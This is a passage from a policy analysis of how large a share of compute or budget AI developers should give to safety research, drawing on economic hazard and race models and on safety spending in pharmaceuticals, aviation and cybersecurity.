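[*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × the rate at which *F* is rising] × e^(−*S*)

The first term is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates each month. The second is the danger of training a stronger model. Knowledge reduces both, and a year of safety research at the 5 percent share cuts all later hazard by almost two thirds. If the total hazard over the period is *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75 percent.

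A regulator then chooses the shares that minimize this probability, within two limits. Under the deadline, no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might otherwise overtake the developer. In Gan's main case, the service budget caps customers' losses at 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth.

The service budget largely determines the safety share. Gan assumes that the value of AI services rises with the square root of the compute behind them, so an 11.5 percent loss of value allows the regulator to cut the customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent. If research stays at 50 percent, safety gets the remaining 14.8 percent. Larger budgets give larger shares:

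| Service value that customers give up | Customers' share | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 percent | 5 percent | 75 percent |
| 11.5 percent | 35.2 percent | 14.8 percent | 57.7 percent |
| 34.5 percent | 19.3 percent | 30.7 percent | 40.9 percent |
| 69.1 percent | 4.3 percent | 45.7 percent | 31.2 percent |

Somebody first has to decide how much service customers may lose. The model then converts that decision into a percentage, so it can't determine the right share on its own.

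The other inputs are also judgments. The 18 months, the 75 percent and the 12-month deadline come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. So does a 40 percent risk under strict regulation, which Gan used to work out how productive safety research must be. Gan assumed the starting shares and the tenfold speed-up of research. Gan treats 75 percent as the top of a range and repeats the main calculations with 25 percent. The comparisons between policies deserve more attention than the probabilities.

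### Who should give up the compute

If the extra compute for safety comes from the share that serves customers, they get less service during the takeoff period, but every new capability arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, customers lose nothing at first, but they wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would release once it had finished.

If only safety matters, it is better to take compute for safety from research than from customers. At the 14.8 percent safety share, another point of compute taken from research cuts the hazard 25 percent more than a point taken from customers, because slowing research gives safety knowledge longer to accumulate before each new capability arrives. Whether that benefit is worth the delay depends on how much of the compute customers could use after the takeoff period. If they could use 95 percent of it at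 once, delay deprives them of a lot of service, and taking compute from customers removes about a third more hazard per unit of lost service than taking it from research. If they could never use more than 45 percent, delay deprives them of little, and taking compute from research removes about a third more. The two sources remove equal hazard per unit of lost service when customers could use 63.5 percent.

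That threshold is less precise than it looks, because it depends on the model's assumptions. With a service budget of 34.5 percent, taking compute from capability research does less harm than taking it from customers, however much they could use, because each further chip taken from customers does more harm. The same is true if the value of AI services tails off faster than the square root, which Gan chose and did not estimate. If it tails off more slowly, the compute should always come from customers.

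If research takes more than 64 percent of compute, slowing it a little does so little harm that extra compute for safety should always come from research. Gan calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That suggests Anthropic should take compute for extra safety work from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below the 64 percent threshold.

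### Why safety research should come early

The regulator can reduce the risk further by changing the safety share over time. If it gives safety 25.8 percent of compute until *F* reaches 0.3 and 5 percent afterwards, adjusting customers' share to match, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 52.1 percent. A constant share that has the same effect on customers lowers it to 57.7 percent. A twelve-stage schedule, which starts with more than a third of compute in safety and falls to 5 percent by the halfway point in capability, lowers it to 51 percent. When the starting risk is 25 percent, the twelve-stage schedule lowers it to about 14 percent.

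Early research has two advantages in the model. The knowledge protects against nearly all the danger still to come, and customers lose less when chips go to research while models are weaker and total compute is smaller. The early period is long because capability rises slowly at first. By Gan's formula, *F* reaches 0.3 only after about 12 of the 18 months.

The two-stage schedule uses no more compute than the constant share. Total compute grows so fast that 25.8 percent of it in the first 12 months and 5 percent in the last six come to about 14 percent of the compute in the whole period. The two schedules would therefore count as nearly equal under a pledge totalled over several years, like OpenAI's. A company could also meet such a pledge by doing most of the research at the end, when it does the least good in Gan's model.

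The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is worth most later, when AI can help with safety research, which supports the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is partly about how much AI will help. In Gan's main case, safety compute could rise relative to customer compute only if safety research became more than about three times as productive during the takeoff period. A gain that large seems plausible when capability research becomes ten times as fast.

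Gan's main case also assumes that what researchers learn about weak models remains fully useful for strong ones. If methods stop working as models change, early research protects against less of the later danger. In the same case, learning depends on the share of compute devoted to safety rather than the amount, so researchers learn as much from 5 percent in the first month as in the last, when 5 percent is eight times as much compute. Different assumptions on these points would weaken the argument for starting early and could reverse it.

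### Choosing a share without knowing how safety research works

Gan also finds that a regulator loses little by committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works. Here Gan compares constant shares only with one another, so the result doesn't contradict the gain of almost 7 percentage points from a varying schedule.

The test uses 13 possible technologies. In one, safety research is a quarter as productive as in the main case. In others, knowledge loses value as models improve, or danger continues after the takeoff period. For each technology, Gan finds the constant shares that a fully informed regulator would choose. Gan then looks for a single choice that fits the budget in all 13 and has the smallest worst-case shortfall. In the ten technologies where safety work does not advance capability, this single choice is at most 0.28 percentage points worse than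 the informed regulator's choice.

Customers' losses depend on how many chips go to safety, not on whether the research succeeds or fails. A regulator who wants as much protection as the budget allows therefore assigns about the same number of chips to safety in either case.

The reasoning fails when safety work also advances capability. In the remaining three technologies, an hour of safety research improves capability as much as 12 minutes of capability research. Better models then arrive sooner and make up for some of the service that customers lose. An informed regulator would use the saving for more safety research, but one who must stay within the budget under every technology can't rely on that saving. In the main case the loss reaches 5.9 percentage points. The regulator therefore gains more from learning how much safety work improves capability than from learning how productive it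 is, so classifying dual-use work matters for choosing the share as well as for checking it.

The danger can be large even when the loss from ignorance is small. If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main case, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 97.9 percent, and the chosen share lowers it by about one percentage point.

### Jones on what a society should spend

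In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of national income should go to reducing that risk. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of its GDP in lost economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Jones argues that a comparable sacrifice may be worthwhile if the risk of extinction from AI is at least as high.

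If *s* is now the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best share satisfies

*s* / (1 − *s*) = η × δ × *V*

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the probability of extinction, and *V* is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. The formula is the marginal rule with η × δ × *V* in place of *b*/*a*. Unlike *b*/*a*, η and δ change as spending rises, so the formula doesn't give a share that is right in all conditions.

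For a rough calculation, Jones takes the $10 million at which US agencies commonly value a life and divides it by annual consumption of $56,000 per person, which gives about 180. With a 1 percent risk and a cautious 0.01 for η, the result is

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018

or about 1.8 percent of GDP.

Jones's full model gives 15.8 percent of GDP a year. It assumes a 1 percent risk after ten years, half of which money could remove, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The answer is almost nine times as high mainly because η comes out at 0.275 instead of 0.01. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

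| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 percent |
| Risk of 0.5 percent instead of 1 | 8.3 percent |
| Risk of 2 percent | 23.2 percent |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP would remove 20 percent of the removable risk | 7.2 percent |
| A year's GDP would remove 80 percent of the removable risk | 12.5 percent |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2 percent |
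| Future people count too, as many as are alive today | 29.5 percent |

High productivity alone doesn't justify spending a large share on safety research, because the best share can fall as spending becomes more effective. The best share is higher when spending a year's GDP would remove 50 percent of the removable risk than when it would remove 80 percent or 20 percent. At 80 percent the problem takes less money to solve, and at 20 percent the money does less good.

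The best amount to spend is zero if the risk is a tenth of its level in the main case, or if spending is a fifth as effective. Jones ran the model 10 million times with varying assumptions, and the average best amount was 8.1 percent of GDP. About a third of the runs gave zero, and 65 percent gave at least 1 percent.

These figures are shares of GDP, and they don't convert easily into shares of a company's compute. One percent of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year, several times what Anthropic spends on all its compute. Jones's argument is strong evidence that a 1 percent risk of extinction would justify a great deal of spending if the spending worked, but Larkfield can't use it to decide whether to promise 15 percent or 30.

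### Why competing developers may spend too little

Jones's calculation includes the harm to everyone. A company that would bear only part of that harm has less reason to spend on safety, and competition reduces its incentive further. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a firm's chance of winning the race equals its share of the firms' total performance. In the basic version, each firm may also cause a disaster, in which case no one gets the prize.

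A simplified version with two firms shows what follows. Suppose that Larkfield has one rival, an equally invented company called Westmere, with the same amount of compute. Each divides its chips between capability and safety, and its chance of winning is its share of their combined capability compute. The odds that a firm avoids causing a disaster are 7 to 1 if it gives safety 20 percent of its compute, and 14 to 1 if it gives 40 percent. The prize is worth 100. On average the firms can expect:

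| Safety shares | Larkfield's expected prize | Westmere's expected prize | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 20 percent | 38.3 | 38.3 | 23 percent |
| Larkfield 40, Westmere 20 | 35.0 | 46.7 | 18 percent |
| Both 40 percent | 43.6 | 43.6 | 13 percent |

Larkfield would lose by moving to 40 percent alone. The higher share would make a disaster less likely, but Westmere would get much of that benefit and a better chance of winning. If both firms were at 40 percent, either could gain by going back to 20. But both do better when they are both at 40 than when they are both at 20, so each could sincerely support a compulsory 40 percent minimum even though it would never adopt that share alone.

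Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when more firms share the same total resources, more of those resources go to speed and less to safety. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect the technology to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate" (UChicago Harris, 2026).

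In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hit every player alike, so it cancels out of each player's decision about how soon to act, and even an enormous one deters nobody. This result depends on the risk being the same whatever a single player does. In the example with Larkfield and Westmere, each firm adds a risk of its own, so both choose to spend something on safety.

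Economic models give different answers on whether one firm's pledge would change its rivals' behaviour. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm convincingly commits to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that rivals slow down only partly. In the two-firm example, Westmere's best reply to a 40 percent pledge is to raise its own share from 20 to about 21 percent. Jensen and colleagues find that giving cheaper compute to a firm that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its competitor often makes a disaster more likely, because the competitor cuts back on safety to keep up. A lone pledge may still be worth making, but these results give little reason to expect others to follow.

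A common minimum helps most when it is higher than firms would choose for themselves, covers every serious competitor and takes compute away from capability research. In the two-firm example, safety compute can only come from capability research, but a real company could take it from the compute that serves customers instead. In Gan's race model, three competing developers finish the takeoff period in 18 months with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Requiring each developer to use 25 percent of its compute for safety lowers the probability to 53.6 percent. A common limit on capability research, set at the level that is best for the three developers together, lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the probability to 4.1 percent.

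## Pharmaceuticals and aerospace: ratios that result from safety standards

In Gan's race model, a government fixes the safety share and the level of risk follows from it. For medicines and airliners, a regulator instead decides what evidence of safety a company must produce before it can sell, and the company spends whatever that takes. The resulting safety shares can be high, but as in the nuclear industry, they are not set as targets. Both industries also have experience with promises and fixed sums. Drug companies owe the US regulator about 2,000 follow-up studies, and a US settlement obliges Boeing to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

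### Where drug companies' research money goes

Researchers first test a possible medicine in the laboratory and on animals, partly to find out which doses are poisonous. In Phase I they give it to a small number of people, mainly to see what dose they tolerate. In Phase II they give it to patients to see whether it seems to work, and in Phase III they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Phase IV studies take place after the medicine goes on sale.

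PhRMA, the American pharmaceutical trade group, asks its members what they spend on each stage. PhRMA (2022) gives the figures for 2021, when spending totaled $102 billion. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026), from the European trade federation EFPIA, reprints the American figures for 2024.

| Stage | Share of research spending, 2021 | Share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before human testing | 14.7 percent | 15.0 percent |
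| Phase I | 9.0 percent | 7.0 percent |
| Phase II | 11.5 percent | 10.2 percent |
| Phase III | 28.7 percent | 27.4 percent |
| Approval, Phase IV and uncategorized | 36.0 percent (4.9, 12.9 and 18.2) | 40.4 percent |

PhRMA's spending categories don't list animal toxicology separately. The first category covers the work from making a substance to first giving it to a person, so it combines the search for effective drugs with toxicity tests. Phase IV is equally broad, since it includes any research after a product goes on sale. The small falls in the three trial phases don't show that companies tested less, because companies left a good deal of their spending unclassified.

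PhRMA counts the cost of developing quality control as research but excludes the cost of running it every day. The same distinction separates research on misuse filters from safeguard overhead.

Estimates of the cost of developing a medicine show how much spending can rise, without anyone planning it, when a standard drives it. EFPIA cites a 2024 report from an Austrian health-research institute, which uses the economist Joseph DiMasi's method. In 2022 dollars, the estimated cost of bringing one new medicine to market rises more than fivefold, from $594 million in DiMasi's 1991 study to $1.4 billion in the 2003 study and $3.3 billion in the 2016 study. But the estimates don't separate safety from other costs, and much of the money goes on failures, since only one or two of every 10,000 substances that laboratories make become medicines.

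### Why trials test safety and benefit together

A regulator can't judge a medicine's safety without knowing its benefits. Side effects that are acceptable in a cancer drug would be unacceptable in a headache pill, and a patient can die from taking a harmless but ineffective drug instead of a treatment that works. A Phase III trial therefore records benefits and side effects in the same patients, and most of its cost goes toward measuring both.

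The share of a drug trial's budget that goes to safety depends on how shared costs are counted. Suppose a trial costs $100 million. A trial that recorded only whether the medicine worked might cost $85 million, and one that recorded only side effects might cost $90 million, because each would need nearly all the same patients, doctors and clinics. Safety's share is 15 percent if we count only the $15 million that recording side effects adds, and 90 percent if we count the full cost of a trial that recorded only side effects.

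The same problem affects the industry's totals. Counting only Phase I, the stage most clearly about safety, gives a low estimate of 9 percent of research spending in 2021. The true minimum is probably somewhat higher, because this leaves out animal toxicology. Counting all three trial phases, the approval stage and Phase IV gives a high estimate of 67 percent. Adding all the work before human testing would raise that to 82 percent, but would include the search for new drugs. PhRMA's members spent about 21 percent of their sales on research, so the low and high estimates equal 2 and 14 percent of sales.

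Even a good trial misses rare side effects. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients. For one that occurs in one patient in 10,000, they need about 30,000, more than most companies could recruit before approval. Regulators accept this limitation and ask for further studies once the medicine is in use.

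### Follow-up studies that companies owe

A company has a strong incentive to finish the studies needed for approval, because it can't sell the medicine until it does. That incentive doesn't apply to follow-up studies, since the medicine is already on sale. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can legally require some of these studies, and for others it accepts a company's written commitment. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms* lists 1,636 required studies still open on September 30, 2024, of which 489 (30 percent) were behind schedule. Among the 885 that the FDA had required under its powers to investigate serious safety risks, 218 (25 percent) were behind.

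Those percentages make the companies look better than they should by counting a study as on schedule if its starting date hasn't arrived yet. Without such studies, 40 percent of the open safety studies were behind. But the percentages also leave out every study that a company has finished, which makes the companies look worse. A fairer method is to follow all the studies that the FDA set in one year. The following table shows the status of the 316 required studies and 100 written commitments from fiscal year 2018, six to seven years later.

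| Status on September 30, 2024 | Required studies | Written commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Fulfilled | 35 percent | 69 percent |
| Final report submitted, no decision yet | 6 percent | 6 percent |
| Under way and on schedule | 10 percent | 2 percent |
| Not yet due to start | 4 percent | 0 percent |
| Delayed | 24 percent | 10 percent |
| Released by the FDA | 20 percent | 13 percent |

The written commitments did better than the required studies, but this is weak evidence that voluntary promises work. The required studies include trials in children, which often have to wait for safety results from adults. These trials make up just over half of the required studies now behind schedule. The commitments also differ from OpenAI's pledge on compute, because each one specifies a particular study and a timetable, and the drug company has to report on it to a regulator every year.

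"Released" means that the company no longer has to do the study, because it has become impractical or useless or the company has withdrawn the product. In fiscal year 2024 the FDA closed 237 required studies, and 81 of them, about a third, were releases. In 19 of those cases it issued a revised requirement instead. The FDA may have had good reasons for every release, but the number of closed studies overstates how many obligations companies fulfilled.

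Companies also miss reporting deadlines. Of the 750 annual progress reports they owed the FDA in fiscal year 2024, they submitted 78 percent on time and did not submit 13 percent that year.

A company that misses the original timetable for a required safety study breaks the law unless it can show good cause, and the FDA can take enforcement action. The FDA's report counts delays but doesn't show how often the agency penalizes companies for them. A 2007 law also requires the FDA to review the backlog of older studies every year, decide which ones to revise or drop, and give the others starting dates and estimated completion dates.

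The FDA measures delay against the original timetable even if it has since agreed that a company needs more time, with an exception for some extended studies in children. An AI pledge could copy this rule. An AI company that postponed its promised safety research to the last year of the pledge would then have to keep reporting it as late.

The figures also suggest that the timing of an obligation matters. If a company must meet a requirement before it can sell a product, failing to meet it blocks the sale, while a requirement that falls due after the sale depends on somebody enforcing it. OpenAI's pledge resembled the second kind, since the company could release its products without fulfilling it. A stronger pledge would prevent the company from releasing its next model until it had finished the safety research promised with the last one.

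### Matching the checking to the harm

Engineers can't prove an airliner's safety by trial the way drug companies test medicines. The US limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Showing by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, that an aircraft meets this limit would take about three billion flight-hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

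For software, aviation regulators instead accept evidence of how carefully the developers built and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C. Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if a piece of software failed. This determines the software's level, which sets how much checking it needs.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
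| A | Catastrophic, such as a crash | Each condition must change a decision's outcome on its own |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injuries | Each decision must come out both ways |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Each statement must run |
| D | Minor | Tests against the main requirements only |
| E | None | The standard asks for nothing |

Suppose software sounds an alarm if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is either low or slow. A single test that sets off the alarm can run every statement, which is enough for Level C. Level B needs a second test in which the alarm stays silent. Level A needs at least four tests, because they must show that each of the three conditions can change the result while the other two stay the same. A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests at Level A, so ten conditions need at least 11. Level B would still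 need only two, while trying every combination would take 1,024. At the higher levels, people other than the author must also do more of the checking.

DO-178C doesn't set a percentage of the budget for checking software, and the percentage can vary a lot between projects that comply equally well. Suppose two projects each spend $10 million on writing software, and checking costs twice as much as writing at Level A and half as much at Level D. If one project spends 80 percent of its writing budget on Level A software and the rest on Level D, checking costs $17 million, or 63 percent of the total. If the other project reverses those proportions, checking costs $8 million, or 44 percent. These costs are invented, but any real percentage for certification also means little without the mix of levels behind it. A figure that comes only from a company selling test tools deserves extra caution,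 because the company benefits if checking looks expensive.

The cost of independent checking is easier to measure when a separate organisation does it. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program, which is separate from the development teams, examines the software for the agency's most critical missions. But the program's budget would understate what NASA spends on checking, because developers also test their own code, and that testing is included in each mission's cost. An AI company that reported only what it paid outside assessors would likewise understate its safety work.

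A scheme like DO-178C also gives companies a reason to understate how dangerous a failure would be, because a lower software level requires less work. The regulator therefore needs accurate information from the companies. Boeing withheld such information in a case that concerned pilot training rather than software levels.

### Boeing's $455 million

The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS. Boeing has admitted that its employees deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, about how much MCAS could do. As a result, the FAA let airlines give their pilots less training for the new aircraft, and pilots' manuals didn't mention MCAS. Boeing gained $243.6 million by avoiding the cost of training in full flight simulators. In October 2018 and March 2019, two of the aircraft crashed after MCAS activated, killing 346 people.

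In January 2021 Boeing avoided prosecution for fraud by agreeing to terms that included an effective programme to prevent further fraud. The Justice Department decided in May 2024 that Boeing had broken this agreement. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), the settlement now in force, gives the reasons. Boeing had taken what the department called "considerable steps", such as strengthening its yearly review of compliance risks, but these did not cover one source of danger. Between 2021 and 2023 Boeing's own safety assessments found that doing assembly work out of sequence could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. Senior executives still gave priority to moving aircraft through the factory, and the compliance department took no part in the assessments.

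The next settlement, set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024), added a spending requirement. Boeing would have pleaded guilty and invested at least $455 million in its compliance, quality and safety programmes during three years of probation. The department said this was about 75 percent more per year than Boeing had planned to spend on its corporate compliance programme in 2024.

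That comparison makes the requirement look stricter than it was. The $455 million comes to about $152 million a year, which implies a planned compliance budget of about $87 million. But the $87 million covered only compliance, while spending on quality and safety also counted towards the $152 million. If Boeing was already spending another $100 million a year on quality and safety, which seems a low guess for a company that builds airliners, it could have met the requirement without spending more.

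A judge rejected the plea deal in December 2024, but the same sum reappeared in the agreement of May 29, 2025, without a baseline. While the terms were still in draft, Radical Compliance's *Boeing Settlement Prepares for Landing* asked whether Boeing's earlier increases in spending would count. Some could under the final text, because the total includes spending since July 24, 2024, ten months before Boeing signed. The period runs until two years after the signing or after Boeing hired a compliance consultant, whichever came later, so it should end no earlier than May 29, 2027. The minimum therefore averages no more than about $160 million a year.

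The spending clause has only one rule about what counts. Boeing may include what it spends to carry out the consultant's recommendations, but not the consultant's fees. At the start and then at least twice a year, it must give the department proof of how much it has invested. If it falls short, the department can extend the agreement by up to a year or prosecute.

Of the six parts of a commitment, Boeing's has three that OpenAI's lacked or left vague: a clear period, a check and a serious remedy. But OpenAI listed the research it had in mind, whereas Boeing's "compliance, quality, and safety programs" could cover a large part of what an aircraft factory does anyway.

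The agreement requires Boeing to prove how much it invested, but doesn't require anyone to show that the $455 million made an aircraft safer. Boeing's chief executive must also certify at the end that the company's anti-fraud programme is reasonably designed. The consultant assesses that programme too, but doesn't review Boeing's engineering or manufacturing decisions. The agreement leaves those to the FAA, which is sensible because the consultant is an expert in fraud.

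Outsiders will also learn less than under the plea deal, which called for a government-chosen monitor to file a public summary of each annual report. Boeing proposed the present consultant for the department's approval, and the consultant's reports stay confidential unless the department decides otherwise. The agreement doesn't require Boeing to publish its proof of spending.

The settlement has survived its challenges in court. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the judge dismissed the criminal case on November 6, 2025. An appeals court turned down petitions from victims' families in March 2026 and refused to rehear the matter in May. Bloomberg's *Boeing Avoids US Criminal Charge in 737 Max Jet Crash Case* (2025) reports that the judge criticised the agreement while granting the dismissal, and puts the settlement at $1.1 billion. That includes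 $444.5 million for the families and a further fine of $243.6 million. The required investment seems to account for about 40 percent of the total and, unlike the other two payments, buys things that Boeing keeps.

Fines since then for safety violations are poor evidence about whether the required spending worked. In 2026 Boeing paid the FAA $3.1 million for a series of violations, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). A regulator can take years to punish a violation, so that fine may reflect conduct from before the spending began. To judge the spending by results, the department would have needed to choose a measure in 2024, such as the number of defects inspectors found per aircraft, and record its level before the spending began.

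### What an AI company's share can be compared with

The two-thirds of drug companies' research that counts as safety includes every large trial, and these trials also test whether a medicine works. That share is therefore not a good reason for AI companies to give two-thirds of their own research to safety. Anthropic left out research with that sort of double purpose when it calculated that safety took 6 percent of its research compute. The drug industry's share would be much nearer to the low estimate of 9 percent if it were counted the same way. The drug industry's broadest count would add most of Anthropic's testing and much of its training in good behaviour to Anthropic's share, but Anthropic hasn't published a figure for that.

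Even the 9 percent and the 6 percent can't be compared fairly. One is a share of money and the other a share of compute, and drug companies spend heavily on doctors and patients in trials, an expense with no equivalent in a data centre. The purposes also differ, since a drug trial applies established methods to one product, while much AI safety research is an attempt to find methods that work at all. The testing that an AI company does on a model before release is closer to a drug trial. If a company published the cost of that testing as a share of the model's whole development cost, the figure could reasonably be compared with the share that drug companies spend on trials, provided that both counted failed products in the same way.

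Aviation's method of deciding how much checking to do applies better to AI than any of its percentages. An AI company could demand far more evidence for a model that can change its own training code than for one that summarises emails, so that the cost of checking would depend on the danger. Somebody independent would need to assign the danger levels, as the 737 MAX case illustrates.

DO-178C's tests do not transfer well to language models. They depend on engineers being able to write down what software should do and trace each requirement to particular lines of code. A language model's behaviour comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, and the program that runs those numbers is comparatively short. A single question might run nearly every statement in that program, so an AI company could come close to the statement coverage required for Level C in an afternoon while learning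 almost nothing about how its model would behave.

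## Cybersecurity budgets: rules of thumb and required shares

Cybersecurity has no equivalent of aviation's limit on catastrophic failures. Attackers adapt to defences, so a company can't test its systems once and know how often they will fail. Many companies instead judge their security spending by what others spend, usually as a share of the information technology (IT) budget. After a bank was attacked in 2011, South Korea made this kind of comparison a rule for its financial firms.

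### What organisations spend

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, surveys security spending every year. Its *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025) put security at 9 percent of IT budgets in 2024, with median security spending of €1.5 million per organisation. These figures cover equipment, software, staff, contractors and outsourcing. ENISA's survey used telephone interviews with 1,080 organisations in critical sectors such as energy, banking and health, 83 percent of them large. The interviewers accepted rough estimates. The agency did not weight the sample by the size of each country's market, so the 9 percent describes only the organisations surveyed.

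The American research firm IANS gets a somewhat higher figure from 587 security chiefs, most of them in the United States. Its *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025) shows that security's average share of IT spending rose from 8.6 percent in 2020 to 11.9 percent in 2024, then fell to 10.9 percent in 2025. Its *Large Enterprise CISOs Face Budget and Expectations Disconnect* (2026) also describes a falling share at companies with revenue above $1 billion.

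Other surveys give lower figures. The research firm Gartner (2024) surveyed only 23 organisations. Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* reports on a survey of retail and hospitality companies, and the consultancy Avasant gives an estimate in *IT Security Making Up More of the IT Budget* (2025).

| Source | Organisations | Security's share of the IT budget |
|---|---|---|
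| IANS | 587, mostly American | 10.9 percent on average |
| Philippou and colleagues | 1,080 in the EU | 9 percent |
| Avasant | The consultancy's benchmark | About 7 percent, up from about 2 a decade earlier |
| Help Net Security | Retail and hospitality companies | 5.8 percent |
| Gartner | 16 that include security in the IT budget | Most often 4 to 5.9 percent |

A company that spends 6 percent of its IT budget on security could thus look negligent or normal, depending on which survey its directors read. Figures within one survey can also be hard to reconcile. In the retail survey, security spending averages 0.75 percent of revenue and IT spending averages 3.9 percent, which implies that security is 19 percent of IT spending, not the reported 5.8 percent. The averages may come from different sets of companies, or some companies may keep security outside the IT budget.

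The share of revenue spent on security also varies with company size. Jones (2026), in *AI is now leading driver of new cybersecurity spending*, reports security budgets of about $1 million at companies with revenue of up to $100 million, and more than $30 million at those with revenue above $10 billion. At these budgets, a company with $100 million in revenue would spend about 1 percent of it on security, and one with $10 billion would spend about 0.3 percent.

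Changes over time can also mislead, because each survey covers a different group. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2* reports that security's share rose by 1.9 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. But that edition also added new sectors, and Philippou and colleagues warn that changes in the sample can look like changes in spending.

### Cloud contracts and shared staff

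When a company rents computing from a cloud provider, part of the price pays for the provider's guards, encryption and monitoring. The company usually records the whole bill as IT spending, so moving to the cloud can lower its security share without making it less secure. Similarly, a system administrator who spends one day a week installing security updates may appear in the accounts only as IT staff.

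Suppose an organisation has an IT budget of €20 million and lists €1.8 million of that as security. Its cloud contracts include another €300,000 for security, and ten administrators, who cost €100,000 each, spend a fifth of their time on security.

| Method of counting | Security share |
|---|---|
| Listed security spending only | 9.0 percent |
| Also counting security in cloud contracts | 10.5 percent |
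| Also counting the administrators' time | 11.5 percent |
| Listed spending, with security left out of the IT total | 9.9 percent |
| Listed spending, after the IT budget grows by €5 million | 7.2 percent |

The last row resembles what IANS thinks happened in 2025, when companies spent heavily on AI and cloud infrastructure. Security budgets still grew by 4 percent on average that year. If the same companies had answered in both years, IT spending would have needed to grow by about 14 percent to produce the reported fall in security's share. Some of the fall may come from a change in which companies answered.

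AI also makes it harder to say which budget pays for security. In IANS's 2026 survey of 500 American security executives, 69 percent named AI as a priority for new money (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). Hinton (2026), in *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*, adds that 38 percent of organisations pay for AI out of IT, data or innovation budgets. If one of those budgets pays for a tool that detects intruders, the tool could make the company safer without adding to its recorded security spending.

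Measuring security by its share of IT staff avoids the cloud problem, but that share can fall simply because IT teams grow. Philippou and colleagues found that security staff made up 10.6 percent of IT staff, the lowest share in the survey's history. They attribute the fall mainly to growth in IT teams, not to cuts in security. Organisations were also spending more on technology and outside services, so a headcount would leave out some of the protection they were buying.

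### Whether a larger share prevents breaches

It is hard to tell from these surveys whether spending more prevents attacks. Companies often raise their security budgets after a breach, so a simple comparison could make high spending look harmful. Companies that expect more attacks may also spend more, and rich companies can afford both better security and better managers. Hinton reports that in IANS's 2026 survey, 48 percent of security chiefs with growing budgets cited increased risk, and 78 percent of those with shrinking budgets cited company-wide cost-cutting.

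In 2014 Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that American healthcare organisations had fewer security failures if they had invested in security before an incident rather than after one. The benefit was smaller when they invested under regulatory pressure. In 2017 Corey Angst and colleagues found that adopting more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches at American hospitals, and that the results depended on how seriously the hospitals built it into their work.

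Both studies give reason to be cautious about required shares, since a hospital can buy a product to satisfy a regulator and then use it badly. But neither study measured security's share of the IT budget, and neither was a randomized experiment, so the hospitals that invested early may also have been better run in other ways. A stronger test would compare companies just above and just below the size at which a spending rule began to apply.

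Direct measures of security are more informative than a budget share, because an organisation can spend the average 9 percent and still be slow to repair vulnerabilities and fail to test its security. In the European survey, 28 percent of organisations took more than three months to repair critical vulnerabilities, and 30 percent had not tested or assessed their security in the past year.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

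In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, published a model of how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. Without further protection, the chance of a breach is *v* and a breach would cost *L*, so the expected loss is *vL*. If the company spends *z*, the chance falls to *S*(*z*). The company should choose the *z* that minimizes its total expected cost:

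*z* + *S*(*z*) × *L*

Gordon and Loeb assume that the company knows these quantities and cares only about the average outcome. They also assume that each further dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before, and that no amount of money reduces it to zero. They studied two families of functions for *S*:

*S*(*z*) = *v* / (*αz* + 1)^*β*

*S*(*z*) = *v*^(*αz* + 1)

The constants *α* and *β* measure how productive the spending is. In both families, the best amount to spend is never more than 1/*e* of the expected loss, or about 37 percent. (*e* is the mathematical constant 2.718.)

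Suppose that Larkfield, the invented AI company, has a 50 percent chance of a breach that would cost $10 million. Its expected loss is $5 million. With the first function and *β* equal to 1, the best spending depends on *α* as follows, with *z* in millions of dollars:

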